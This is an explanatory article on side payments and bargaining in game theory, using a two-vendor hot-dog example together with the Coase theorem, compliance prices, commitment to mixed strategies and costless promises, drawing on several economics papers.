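# Side payments and bargaining power: when a stronger player can pay a weaker one to cooperate

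## The players, the game and the payment

In game theory, a side payment is money that one player gives another, usually on condition of what the other player does. Side payments matter when players who each look after their own interests reach a wasteful outcome. One player would gain a lot if the other changed course, but the other would lose a little by changing and so won't do it unless paid. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) is a theoretical study of players who can promise each other money before a game starts. Jackson and Wilkie's examples are large donors who match the gifts of smaller ones, employers who match their staff's donations to charity, and international fishing and pollution agreements that include payments.

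### Two hot-dog sellers

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate the problem with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. This version of their example uses smaller numbers. Every morning, Alice and Bob each take a cart to either the beach, where there are 100 customers, or the airport, where there are 40. Neither knows where the other is going. A seller alone at a location serves everyone there, and two sellers at the same location split the customers equally. Alice makes $2 per customer and Bob makes $1.

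A payoff table shows the result of each pair of choices. Alice picks the row, Bob picks the column, and each cell lists Alice's profit, then Bob's.

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | **100**, **50** | **200**, 40 |
| Alice: airport | 80, **100** | 40, 20 |

The bold figures show the highest payoff each player can get given what the other does. If Bob is at the beach, Alice gets 100 at the beach and 80 at the airport. If Bob is at the airport, she gets 200 at the beach and 40 at the airport. The beach is therefore a strictly dominant strategy for her, which means it gives her a higher payoff than any other choice, whatever Bob does. The beach is also strictly dominant for Bob, who gets 50 there rather than 40 at the airport when Alice is at the beach, and 100 rather than 20 when she is at the airport.

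So both go to the beach. That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only his own. Bonanno's open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives a quick way to find a Nash equilibrium in a small table, which is to mark every best reply and look for a cell where both numbers are marked. The method also works when no player has a dominant strategy, which Bonanno notes is true of most games.

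### What the equilibrium wastes

Alice and Bob earn $150 between them if both are at the beach, and $240 if Alice stays there and Bob goes to the airport. They earn $180 if Alice is at the airport and Bob is at the beach, and $60 if both are at the airport. The sum of the players' payoffs is their total welfare, and the outcome with the highest total is the efficient one. The equilibrium, with both at the beach, falls $90 short of the efficient outcome because the two carts compete for the same crowd while 40 people at the airport go without hot dogs.

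As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example, dominant strategies lead to a poor result in this game. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players would be better off if both gave up their dominant strategies, so a binding agreement to do that would be enough, without any payment. Here Bob would refuse such an agreement, because he earns $50 in the equilibrium and only $40 in the efficient outcome. Sending him to the airport is therefore not a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It becomes one if Alice pays him $30, since she then ends with $170 instead of $100 and he ends with $70 instead of $50.

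Alice and Bob could manage without money to some extent. Kalai and Kalai point out that players who can bind themselves to the result of a lottery can take turns at the better spot. If Alice and Bob toss a fair coin each morning for the beach and the loser goes to the airport, Alice averages $140 and Bob $70, which beats the equilibrium for both. But the average total is only $210, because half the time the seller with the lower margin has the larger crowd. With a payment, Alice can take the beach every day and Bob can still be better off.

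Payoffs can be added across players only under an assumption called transferable utility, which holds that a dollar is worth the same to every player. Without it, a payoff may only record a ranking. Bonanno stresses that if Alice's utility is 10 for Mexican food and 5 for Japanese food, the numbers mean only that she prefers Mexican, and 100 and −25 would have done as well. Adding such numbers across people makes no sense. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, write the assumption as u($x) = x, meaning that the utility of x dollars is x. A payment then moves welfare from one player to the other without changing the total. This assumption is strong. If Bob is poor and Alice is rich, the same $30 probably means more to him than to her, and people who dislike risk do not value a gamble at its average.

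The table also rests on the assumption that the sellers care only about their own profit. Bonanno warns against this kind of assumption with the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who wants only money never does worse by stealing. One who is fair-minded, and would rather see the other person go home with something than nothing, does better by splitting whatever the other does. The contestants' preferences therefore change the game even when the prize money stays the same. Similarly, if Bob would rather lose $20 than watch Alice double her takings, the profits in the table are not his payoffs.

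### Four meanings of "stronger"

Alice looks like the stronger of the two, but the word can mean at least four things, and they come apart easily.

She earns $2 per customer to Bob's $1, and $100 to his $50 in equilibrium. This difference alone has no bearing on who should pay whom. If Bob also received a pension of $1,000 a day wherever he sold, he would be much richer than she is, but the comparisons that determine each player's choice would stay the same.

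Alice also has more to gain from the efficient outcome. Bob's move to the airport is worth $100 to her and costs him $10. From here on, "stronger player" means the one with more to gain from a particular change, because this is the sense that matters for whether a payment can work. If the change were instead for Alice to go to the airport, Bob would gain $50 and she would lose $20, so he would have reason to pay. Kalai and Kalai describe a simpler case, the sacrifice game, in which only one player can act. If she does nothing, both get zero; if she acts, she loses $1 and the other player gains $101. The other player is the stronger one, despite being no richer at the outset and having no move to make. Kalai and Kalai regard a payment of $51, which leaves each with $50, as the natural outcome.

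Strength can also mean being the only one able to make offers. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies games in which a leader commits to a course of action and to payments that depend on the outcome, and a follower then picks their best option. The leader need not be the player with more to gain. If Bob alone could promise money, he could not get Alice to pay him to leave the beach, so his best plan would be to promise her slightly more than $20 to go to the airport herself. He would keep nearly $80, and their combined payoff would be $180 instead of $240.

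Last, a player may have the better threat. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations involving threats. As Kalai and Kalai describe the extended model, each player first chooses what he will do if talks fail, and those choices set the threat point, the payoffs from which bargaining starts. For Alice and Bob, the most effective threat is to sell at the beach, so the threat point is the equilibrium, 100 and 50. In other games the two can differ. Suppose Bob could also block the road into town, so that neither sold anything. He would never do this for its own sake, because it would cost him his $50. But it would cost Alice $100, and if he could commit to doing it if talks failed, he would bargain from a better position than his profits suggest.

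Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, objected to terms like "bargaining power" for a similar reason. He argued that money, intelligence, physical strength and the ability to bear losses are not reliable advantages and can be handicaps. The advantage often comes from the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows of the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Bob could try the same thing. If Alice could see that he had bound himself to accept no less than $90 for leaving the beach, she would have to choose between $110 with the deal and $100 without it. She would get only $10 of the $90 that the deal creates, even though she has the higher payoffs and far more to gain.

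### Coase's idea

The idea that people can bargain their way out of such situations is usually credited to the economist Ronald Coase. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbouring farm. Say the farmer clears $2 a year from a piece of land on which the cattle destroy $3 worth of crops, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. The cattle-raiser would then pay up to $3 for the land to lie idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so they can strike a bargain. Coase's more surprising claim was that, if the law defines rights clearly and bargaining costs nothing, the use of the land and the size of the herd do not depend on whom the law favours. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping it costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would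 pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up that $3. He weighs the same $3 against the value of the meat in both cases, so the law affects only which of them ends up richer.

The same thing happens in the hot-dog town. If both sellers may use the beach, Alice pays Bob to leave. If the town gives Alice the beach, Bob starts at the airport and cannot pay her enough to share, since sharing would earn him only $10 more and cost her $100. If the town gives Bob the beach, he would earn $100 there and Alice would earn $80 at the airport. Swapping places would earn her $120 more and cost him $60, so she pays him to swap. Under each rule, Alice sells at the beach, Bob sells at the airport, and their total income is $240, but Bob's income varies a great deal with the rule.

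Economists know this as the Coase theorem, a name given by George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found dozens of statements of it, many of them inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted formal proof. Medema's own version is that if agents are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources will go to efficient uses however the rights to them were first distributed. Coase had not set out to prove a theorem, and his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), called it a stepping stone towards studying economies in which transacting does cost something. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this cost Alice and Bob more than $90 a day, they would be right to leave things as they are.

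### A promise that changes the game

Coase left open what form the agreement takes. Jackson and Wilkie restate his reasoning as a single offer. If your action is worth x to me and costs you y, and x is larger than y, I can offer you an amount z between the two for taking it. In their account, the promise must name the actions that trigger the payment, and all the players must hear it before they choose. A court or another third party must also be able to see what the players did and enforce the promise.

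Suppose Alice promises Bob $30 if he goes to the airport. The sellers now face a different table:

| | Bob: beach | Bob: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | **100**, 50 | **170**, **70** |
| Alice: airport | 80, **100** | 10, 50 |

The total in every cell is unchanged. The beach is still Alice's dominant strategy. Bob no longer has a dominant strategy, but he can see that Alice will choose the beach, and in that case the airport now pays him $70 rather than $50. The efficient outcome is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

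The promise must be both conditional and enforceable. If Alice gave Bob $30 in the morning regardless of where he went, he would choose between $80 at the beach and $70 at the airport, so he would go to the beach. If the promise were conditional but not enforceable, nothing would make Alice pay the $30 once she had her $200 in the evening. Bob would expect this and stay at the beach. If the two met every day, Alice's reputation might replace a court in enforcing the promise, but in a single round nothing else can.

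The promise commits Alice to pay but leaves everyone free to choose a place. This is unusual in game theory because it falls between the two branches Bonanno describes, cooperative theory, where players can sign binding agreements, and non-cooperative theory, where they cannot. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players can commit to payments but then choose their actions freely, so a promise works only if it makes the wanted actions an equilibrium of the altered game. Here a promise of $30 does that, as would one of $11 or $99.

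## Check whether there is a price both sides can accept

A payment of $30 works for Alice and Bob, and so do many other amounts. Whether any amount works depends on two numbers. Let b be what the stronger player gains from the change and c be what the weaker player loses from it, both before any payment. For Bob's move to the airport, b is $100 and c is $10.

### The price range

Suppose the stronger player pays t. She ends up b − t better off than in the equilibrium, so she accepts only if t is at most b. The weaker player ends up t − c better off, so he accepts only if t is at least c. Both accept when

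c ≤ t ≤ b.

A payment t that both players will accept exists exactly when c ≤ b. If c ≤ b, t = c works. If c > b, any payment that satisfies the weaker player is more than the stronger player will give. The payment cancels out of total welfare, which changes by (b − t) + (t − c) = b − c, so an acceptable payment exists exactly when the change does not lower total welfare.

Alice can therefore pay Bob anything from $10 to $100. Bob is indifferent at $10 and Alice at $100, so both have a reason to agree to any amount strictly in between. In this game, $10 is the smallest payment that makes the airport Bob's best choice, and also the smallest that leaves him as well off as in the equilibrium. These two minimums can differ in other games.

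The same calculation works when one side would reduce an activity rather than stop it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of an online economics textbook, has an exercise about a factory whose noise keeps nurses awake. The factory makes 120 robots, but the efficient output is 80. The factory would earn between $0 and $80 on each of the last 40 robots, $40 on average, so cutting them costs it $1,600. The noise from each of those robots costs the nurses between $80 and $120, $100 on average, so they gain $4,000. Both sides would accept any payment from the nurses to the factory between $1,600 and $4,000. The payment divides the net gain of $2,400 without changing its size.

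The test applies to one change at a time. On the same cost figures, closing the factory would save the nurses $7,200 but cost the owner $14,400, so no price is acceptable to both sides. A change can also pass the test without being the best one available. For example, paying Alice to go to the airport in Bob's place passes but does not produce the efficient outcome.

Even if there is a price both sides would accept, no one may offer it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives the basic intuition that people harmed by an action can offer a payment that is smaller than their loss but large enough to stop the action. It also cites Jackson and Wilkie's warning that when every player can make promises, making such an offer may not be anyone's best strategy.

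### Why payoff levels do not matter

A player with a much higher payoff can't always buy the other's cooperation, because she will pay no more than she gains from it. Suppose a change takes the first player from 100 to 104 and the second from 10 to 4. The second player would need at least 6 to accept the change. The first could easily hand over 6, but she gains only 4, so she would end up worse off than without the change. No price works for both because the change lowers their total payoff from 110 to 108.

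The player who pays doesn't need to have the higher payoff either. Suppose a change takes a poorer player from 20 to 50 and a richer one from 200 to 195. The poorer player can pay anything from 5 to 30 without leaving either of them worse off than before the change. If he pays 15, he ends with 35 and the richer player with 210, so both gain.

The players' payoff levels don't matter here because b and c are differences between payoffs, and adding a fixed sum, such as Bob's imaginary pension, doesn't change them. Kalai and Kalai call this property shift invariance and make it one of the five axioms for their solution.

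Multiplying a player's payoffs does matter, because it also multiplies the differences between them. If Bob made $12 per customer instead of $1, he would earn $600 at the beach alongside Alice and $480 alone at the airport. Leaving would cost him $120, more than the $100 Alice gains. If he makes more than $10 per customer, there is no payment for moving that both would accept.

The claim that "the player with the larger potential payoff can pay" is correct if we set both players' equilibrium payoffs to zero and count only changes from there. Alice then gains $100 if Bob leaves, and Bob avoids a $10 loss if he stays. Alice can pay because her $100 is larger than his $10.

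This starting point also decides who pays, as it did with Coase's straying cattle. Another of Coase's examples, an English case from 1879 (in a passage reprinted in Whitney's *Coase cases*), helps show how to measure c. A confectioner's machinery disturbed the consulting room of the doctor next door, and the court gave the doctor the right to stop it. If the confectioner paid him to put up with the noise instead, the doctor could adapt by moving, working less or building a wall to deaden it. His loss is the cost of the cheapest option, so if a wall cost £50, he could not truthfully claim to lose £200.

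Sometimes there is no clear starting point for bargaining. CORE Econ recounts that DuPont used the chemical PFOA in West Virginia from the early 1950s, polluting the water of farmers and residents. For many years, only the company knew anything about the chemical's effects. The two sides had no basis for bargaining because the law had given neither DuPont a right to use PFOA nor the residents a right to water free of it, and the residents did not know what they were losing. In 2017, DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million.

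### When both players have to change course

Only Bob has to move to reach the efficient outcome, because Alice sells at the beach with or without a deal. If both players have to change what they do, each also needs a reason not to go back to what they did before.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, prove a version of the test for this situation. A mediator announces a package stating what each player will do and pay, and each player either declines it or must carry out all of it. In any finite game, a suitable package exists for every outcome whose total welfare is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. In the package the proof constructs, each player gets what he could get if the others did their worst to him, plus an equal share of whatever is left. Alice would get $100 plus $45 and Bob $50 plus $45, which means a payment of $55.

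This condition can be too generous in games with several equilibria because it assumes that a player who declines expects the harshest possible response, which Liu and colleagues describe as a non-credible threat. A player who expects a better equilibrium after refusing will demand more. Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, instead name one equilibrium as the status quo and require every player to do at least as well as in it. That equilibrium is the safer baseline for b and c if the players agree on what would happen without a deal.

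The package has to bind actions as well as payments. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which two players get 0.5 each in equilibrium and would get 0.6 each by cooperating. Since both gain, a fully binding agreement would need no payment. But if they can only promise payments, each conditional on the other player cooperating, the first player could get 1 by defecting while her partner cooperates, so he must promise her at least 0.4 to prevent it. That would leave him with 0.2, and he can secure 0.5 by promising nothing and defecting, so she must promise him at least 0.3 in return. She has no reason to promise that much, because she would lose only 0.2 if she withdrew her promise and he defected.

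### Too little cash

The test shows what a player would be willing to pay, which may be more than she has. If Bob wants his money in the morning and Alice has $5, her $100 gain is no help. Where m is the money she can raise by the time the payment is due, the range shrinks to

c ≤ t ≤ the smaller of b and m.

Alice can solve this by paying in the evening, out of her $200. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) models this kind of cash limit, where nobody can promise to pay more at any outcome than they earn there. Players can still support any efficient outcome if each of them ends with at least zero and at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game, provided their contracts are interdependent, so that every promise lapses unless everyone accepts all of them.

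This limit need not prevent a deal between two players. The most Alice would be willing to pay is her gain, which is her new earnings minus her old ones. As long as her old earnings were not negative, her new earnings are enough to cover that payment.

That argument fails when the gain does not come as money. The nurses value quiet at $4,000, but quiet doesn't give them cash to pay the factory. CORE Econ lists limited funds among the practical obstacles to bargaining, giving the example of fishermen who may not be able to afford to pay banana plantations to pollute less. A payer who is short of cash can sometimes buy part of the change. On the textbook's figures, $900 would compensate the factory for making 30 fewer robots, which the nurses value at $3,150. If Alice could put aside $5 each morning, she could pay Bob $10 to stay away every other day.

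### When a dollar is worth more to one side

The proof that a price both sides can accept exists if and only if total welfare does not fall assumes transferable utility. Without that assumption, the equivalence may not hold.

Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of welfare to a rich player and 4 units to a poor one. A change raises the rich player's welfare by 20 units and lowers the poor player's by 60. The rich player will pay up to $20, and the poor player will accept $15 or more, since 15 × 4 = 60. They can settle on $17, although the change itself lowers total welfare by 40 units. The rich player ends up 3 units better off and the poor player 8, but only because moving $17 from the rich player to the poor one adds 51 units.

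If the roles are reversed, the poor player would gain 60 units and the rich one would lose 20. The poor player can offer at most $15 and the rich player wants $20, so they make no deal, although the change would raise total welfare by 40. In both cases, comparing b and c in dollars correctly predicts whether the players can agree, but it is wrong about whether the change itself raises total welfare.

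The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes that mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of markets and other games, typically avoided this problem by assuming that everyone values money equally. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) drop that assumption in *Redistribution Through Markets*. In their model, buyers and sellers differ in how much they value both money and the good, so a planner has to trade off getting goods to those who value them most against redistributing money. Dubey and Sahi let players transfer money or goods, but not utility. They require that nobody end up worse off than under the status quo, which avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's, but they point out that any measure of total welfare requires that comparison.

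Money can also be worth more or less to a person as they become poorer or richer, and this limits Coase's claim that the law does not affect how people use resources. Suppose making noise at night is worth $2,000 to a factory. A nurse with $500 in savings cannot pay enough to stop it. But if the law gave her the right to quiet, she might refuse to sell it for less than $3,000. Whether the nights are quiet would then depend on the law, and in neither case could the two sides agree on a price to change the result. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) reports a proof by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that costless bargaining leads to the same use of resources, whoever holds the rights, only if there are no such wealth effects.

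### Hidden actions and unenforced promises

Alice cannot pay Bob for staying away if nobody can tell where he was. In Dubey and Sahi's model, players choose their strategies in private and only the outcomes are public, so a contract can refer only to outcomes. Alice could instead promise to pay him on days when she serves 100 customers, which happens only if Bob is elsewhere.

Suppose her grill also fails one day in five, and on those days she serves 50 people wherever Bob is. If Bob goes to the airport, he gets paid on four days out of five, so he needs at least $12.50 each time to average $10 a day. Alice will still pay up to $100 on each day the grill works. The range of acceptable prices is slightly narrower, but there is still a price both can accept, provided that Bob doesn't mind the risk and someone can verify her sales. With more players there may be no such price, because several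 of them could have caused the same bad outcome, and a court could not tell whom to hold responsible.

Liu and colleagues mention escrow as an alternative to suing a payer who doesn't pay. A third party holds the money and releases it only if the recipient has done his part.

### A checklist

The questions below apply the test to both examples. The estimate of c needs particular care because the player receiving the money has a reason to exaggerate c.

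| Question | Alice and Bob | Nurses and factory |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without a deal? | Both sell at the beach | The factory makes 120 robots |
| What does the payer gain (b)? | $100 | $4,000 |
| What does the other side lose (c)? | $10 | $1,600 |
| Is b at least as large as c? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the payer raise c in time? | Yes, from the evening's takings | Only with savings or a loan; otherwise they can buy a smaller cut |
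| Can a third party check the action? | Yes, the carts stand in public | Yes, if the factory opens its records |
| Will anyone enforce the promise? | Only with a contract or escrow | Only with a contract or escrow |
| Is a dollar worth the same to both? | If not, a deal is possible but b − c is not the change in welfare | The same caution applies |

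## Find the cheapest offer when only the stronger player can promise money

Any payment over $10 will get Bob to go to the airport, and Alice wants to pay as little as possible. The cheapest offer is easy to find in a game this small, but finding it in a larger game requires a method, because the payer has to choose which action to buy as well as how much to pay. The problem is simplest when only one player can promise money. Suppose that only Alice can, and that she can also commit to her own location before Bob chooses his.

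### A price for every outcome

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a method for this case in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. For each cell of the payoff table, the stronger player works out how much the weaker player could gain by switching to his best alternative while she keeps her own action the same. She has to offer him that much to keep him in the cell, and she has no reason to offer more. She subtracts this amount from her own payoff in the cell, then makes the offer for the cell with the highest result.

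| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Bob's best payoff, given Alice's location | Payment needed | Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beach | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Alice at the beach, Bob at the airport | 200 | 40 | 50 | 10 | **190** |
| Alice at the airport, Bob at the beach | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Both at the airport | 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 | −40 |

Alice does best by selling at the beach and paying Bob $10 to go to the airport, which leaves her with $190. The fifth column shows the compliance price, which is the smallest payment that makes the action the payer wants the weaker player's best choice, given what the payer does.

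To write this in symbols, let x be the payer's action and y the weaker player's. Let U(x, y) be her payoff before any payment and V(x, y) his. Let M(x) be the most he can get without a payment when she plays x. The compliance price is M(x) − V(x, y), and the payer keeps

U(x, y) − [M(x) − V(x, y)].

An earlier paper, *It Pays to Pay in Bi-Matrix Games* (Gupta and Schewe, 2015), calls payments like this bribes. In one example, a travel agent's fee depends on which ticket a customer buys. After subtracting the ticket price, the customer values a Ryanair flight at $200 and an Air India flight at $170. The agent earns $5 from Ryanair and $100 from Air India. Without a discount, the customer flies Ryanair. With a $30 discount, he is willing to fly Air India, and the agent keeps $70 instead of $5. Lufthansa pays the agent the highest fee, $120, but the customer values that flight at only $80, so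 the discount needed would use up the whole fee.

At exactly the compliance price, the weaker player is indifferent. Both papers assume that he then does what the payer wants. Gupta and Schewe (2018), in *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games*, also consider a follower who breaks ties against the payer. She then has to add a little to the payment, and there is no cheapest offer because she could always add less. In practice this hardly matters, since Alice can pay $10.01.

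### Why the payer may not choose the best total

The expression for what the payer keeps can be rearranged as

[U(x, y) + V(x, y)] − M(x).

The weaker player gets M(x), the most he could get without the stronger player's money, and she gets the rest of the players' total welfare. Once she has settled on x, M(x) is fixed, so she does best by paying him to take whichever action makes the total largest. Gupta and Schewe prove this for their bribes, and it also holds for the travel agent, since the Air India flight has the highest combined value on offer, $270.

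Her choice of x doesn't follow the same rule. An action that lowers M(x) saves her money, so she may prefer it even if it also lowers the total. Liu and colleagues have an example in a prisoner's dilemma, where the payer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other player: cooperate | Other player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Payer: cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Payer: defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

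If the payer cooperates, the other player can get 1 by defecting, so she must pay him 0.4 to cooperate and keeps 0.2. If she defects, he can get only 0.2 by defecting too, so she must pay him 0.2 to cooperate and keeps 0.8. She therefore defects and pays him 0.2. This raises their combined payoff from 0.4 to 1.0, but it would be 1.2 if both cooperated.

The same thing happens in a charity example from Jackson and Wilkie. Two people can each give one unit to a public good, which costs the giver 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Without payments, neither gives. If only one of them can promise money, she pays the other person 1 to give and gives nothing herself. She ends with 3 and the other person with 0, although each would have 2 if both gave.

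Gupta and Schewe are more optimistic about this kind of game. They argue that the power to pay leads to the best total payoff in prisoner's dilemmas. In their main example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −10. The payer commits to cooperating and pays the other player 1 to cooperate, so she ends up with −2 and he ends up with 0. She would also end up with −2 if she defected and paid him 2 to cooperate, but he would then end up with −8. She chooses to cooperate only because Gupta and Schewe have the payer settle ties in the other player's favour.

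The claim fails in another of Gupta and Schewe's tables. With the parameter ε set to 0.1, each player gets 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Gupta and Schewe give the total as 1.8, but by their own definition the payer should defect, which would make the total 1. After paying 0.1, she would keep 0.9 if she defected and 0.8 if she cooperated.

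These games have different outcomes because the other player's temptation to defect differs. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the payer will commit to cooperating only if a player gains at most half as much by defecting against a cooperator as by defecting against a defector. In the example with −1 and −8, these gains are 1 and 2, which is the borderline case. In the example from Liu and colleagues, they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the payer defects.

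### Committing to an action as well as a payment

Alice doesn't need to commit to the beach, because it is her dominant strategy with or without the promise. But a payer who wants to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma does need to commit, because once she has bought the other player's cooperation, she would gain by defecting. If he expects her to defect, the payment is too small to keep him cooperating. Gupta and Schewe describe two countries in an arms race, where the more powerful one pledges not to arm and offers the other a trade advantage for doing the same. They think the main obstacle is getting the weaker country to trust the pledge, and that the payment is the easier part.

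A player who can't otherwise commit to an action can sometimes use money to do so. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, she can promise to pay the other player a large sum if she departs from a stated action, which works like posting a bond. Jackson and Wilkie warn that a court might not enforce this promise, since the other player gives nothing in return. But she can get nearly the same effect by making the sum vary slightly with what the other player does.

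Having to commit to a single action can also hurt a player. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both choose at random, each averages 0. But if the player who wins on a match has to announce heads in advance, her opponent will show tails and she will lose 1. Offering a payment can't help her, because her opponent gains only what she loses.

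She can avoid this if she can commit to a mixture, a stated probability of playing each action. The other player must know the probabilities but not see the result of the draw. The payer then never does worse than in her best Nash equilibrium of the base game, because she can announce her part of that equilibrium and promise nothing. Gupta, Deepak and colleagues (2015), in *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games*, similarly prove that in long-running games with several followers, a leader who can pay never does worse than one who can only commit to actions.

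Sauerberg and Oesterheld find the best mixture with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. For each action y that the payer might want to buy, the program chooses probabilities pₓ for her own actions and a payment P so as to maximise

Σ pₓ U(x, y) − P.

The payment can't be negative, the probabilities must add up to 1, and y must be at least as good for the other player as any alternative y′:

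Σ pₓ V(x, y) + P ≥ Σ pₓ V(x, y′).

The payer solves one such program for each of the other player's actions and keeps the best answer. She never needs to pay him to randomise. He would randomise only between actions he values equally, so she can ask for whichever of them she prefers.

Their worked example is a game where the payer needs both a mixture and a payment to gain anything:

| | Other player: Left | Other player: Middle | Other player: Right |
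|---|---|---|---|
| Payer: Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Payer: Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is the payer's dominant strategy, and the other player's best reply is Middle, which gives her 0 and him 2. She would like him to play Left. If she always plays Bottom, she has to pay him 2 to play Left, which is all she would gain. She can lower the payment by playing Top with some probability q, which makes Middle less attractive to him. On average, Middle is then worth 2 − 4q to him, Right is worth 1 − q, and Left is worth nothing without a payment. When q is below 1/3, Middle is his best alternative, so she pays 2 − 4q on average and keeps q. She therefore gains by raising q until it reaches 1/3. Above 1/3, Right is his best alternative and she keeps 1 − 2q, which falls as q rises. Her best choice is q = 1/3, with an average payment of 2/3. She can arrange this by promising him 1 whenever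 the outcome is Bottom and Left.

The payer ends with an average of 1/3, whereas payments or commitment alone would have given her at most 0. Without payments, he prefers Right to Left unless she always plays Top, which loses her 1. Without commitment, paying him to play Left leaves her with nothing if she always plays Bottom. To do better, she would have to play Top some of the time. In equilibrium she plays Top only if it is at least as good for her as Bottom, and Top never gives her more than −1.

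This offer hurts the other player, whose average payoff falls from 2 to 2/3. It also lowers total welfare from 2 to 1. Giving one player the power to pay and commit can therefore leave the two players with less in total than they had in the base game.

Payments matter much less in games with no particular structure. Gupta and Schewe generated 100,000 two-by-two games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. A leader who could commit to a mixture averaged 0.698, and one who could also pay averaged 0.726. The average payment was 0.031. When they gave the leader ten actions instead of two, payments added almost nothing, because a game with more actions is more likely to have an outcome that already suits both players.

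### Promises that cost nothing

A promise of money changes what people do even if the payer never has to pay. Jackson and Wilkie give the example of two players who each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the players could get stuck at B.

Suppose the row player promises to pay the column player 2 if she plays B and he plays A. He now gets 2 from A whatever she does and at most 1 from B, so he will play A. She knows this, so she plays A as well. Her promise removes the worse equilibrium, and she pays nothing because the outcome that would trigger the payment never occurs.

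Monderer and Tennenholtz studied this kind of promise in 2004 under the name k-implementation, where k is the most that the promiser can end up paying. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* describes their model as one in which the promises come from an outsider who has no move in the game. The outsider can make the strategies in a Nash equilibrium dominant and pay nothing, because the promised payments apply only to other outcomes. In the A and B game, an outsider could promise each player 2 for playing A while the other plays B. Playing A would then be dominant for both, and neither would collect. Later work on "internal implementation" studies the case where one of the players makes the promises.

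An outsider who relies on dominant strategies can assume less about the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that followers play an equilibrium, whereas k-implementation assumes only that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is always at least as good and sometimes better.

The promise costs nothing only if people believe it, so the payer must be able to pay even in an outcome she doesn't expect. Under Yamada's cash limit, nobody can promise to pay more in an outcome than they earn in it. The row player earns nothing when the two choices differ, so she could not make her promise.

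### Paid, and worse off than before

A free promise can also put pressure on someone. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* shows how with a small game. To give the game a story, suppose Carol and Dan run workshops that share parts, and both use technical standard A. If they use different standards, each loses 2. If both switch to standard B, Carol gains 10 and Dan loses 3.

| | Dan: A | Dan: B |
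|---|---|---|
| Carol: A | **0**, **0** | −2, −2 |
| Carol: B | −2, **−2** | **10**, −3 |

A is Dan's dominant strategy, so both stay with A and get nothing. By the test for a price both sides can accept, any payment from 3 to 10 would make switching worthwhile for both. One might expect Carol to offer at least 3.

She can get what she wants for a little over 1. Suppose she promises Dan 1.1 if both of them switch, and 2.1 if he switches and she doesn't. The table becomes:

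| | Dan: A | Dan: B |
|---|---|---|
| Carol: A | **0**, 0 | −4.1, **0.1** |
| Carol: B | −2, −2 | **8.9**, **−1.9** |

B is now Dan's dominant strategy. Carol knows he will switch, so she switches too, and the only equilibrium leaves her with 8.9 and Dan with −1.9. If she shrinks the extra 0.1 in each promise toward zero, the payoffs approach 9 and −2. Even with her payment, Dan ends up about 2 worse off than if she had never offered it.

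Carol never pays the promised 2.1, but she needs the promise to get Dan to switch. If she promised only the 1.1 for a joint switch, staying with A would still be an equilibrium, and Dan would prefer it. The larger promise removes that equilibrium, because Dan would rather switch and collect 2.1 than stay. Once Carol is sure to move to B, Dan loses 2 by staying with A alone, so her payment only has to make B slightly better for him than that. Turning down the money wouldn't help him, since the harm comes from her move.

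If Carol can commit to B directly, she doesn't need the larger promise. The compliance price, the least payment that makes complying as good for Dan as his best alternative when she plays B, is −2 − (−3) = 1. The participation price, the least payment that leaves him no worse off than in the original equilibrium, is 0 − (−3) = 3.

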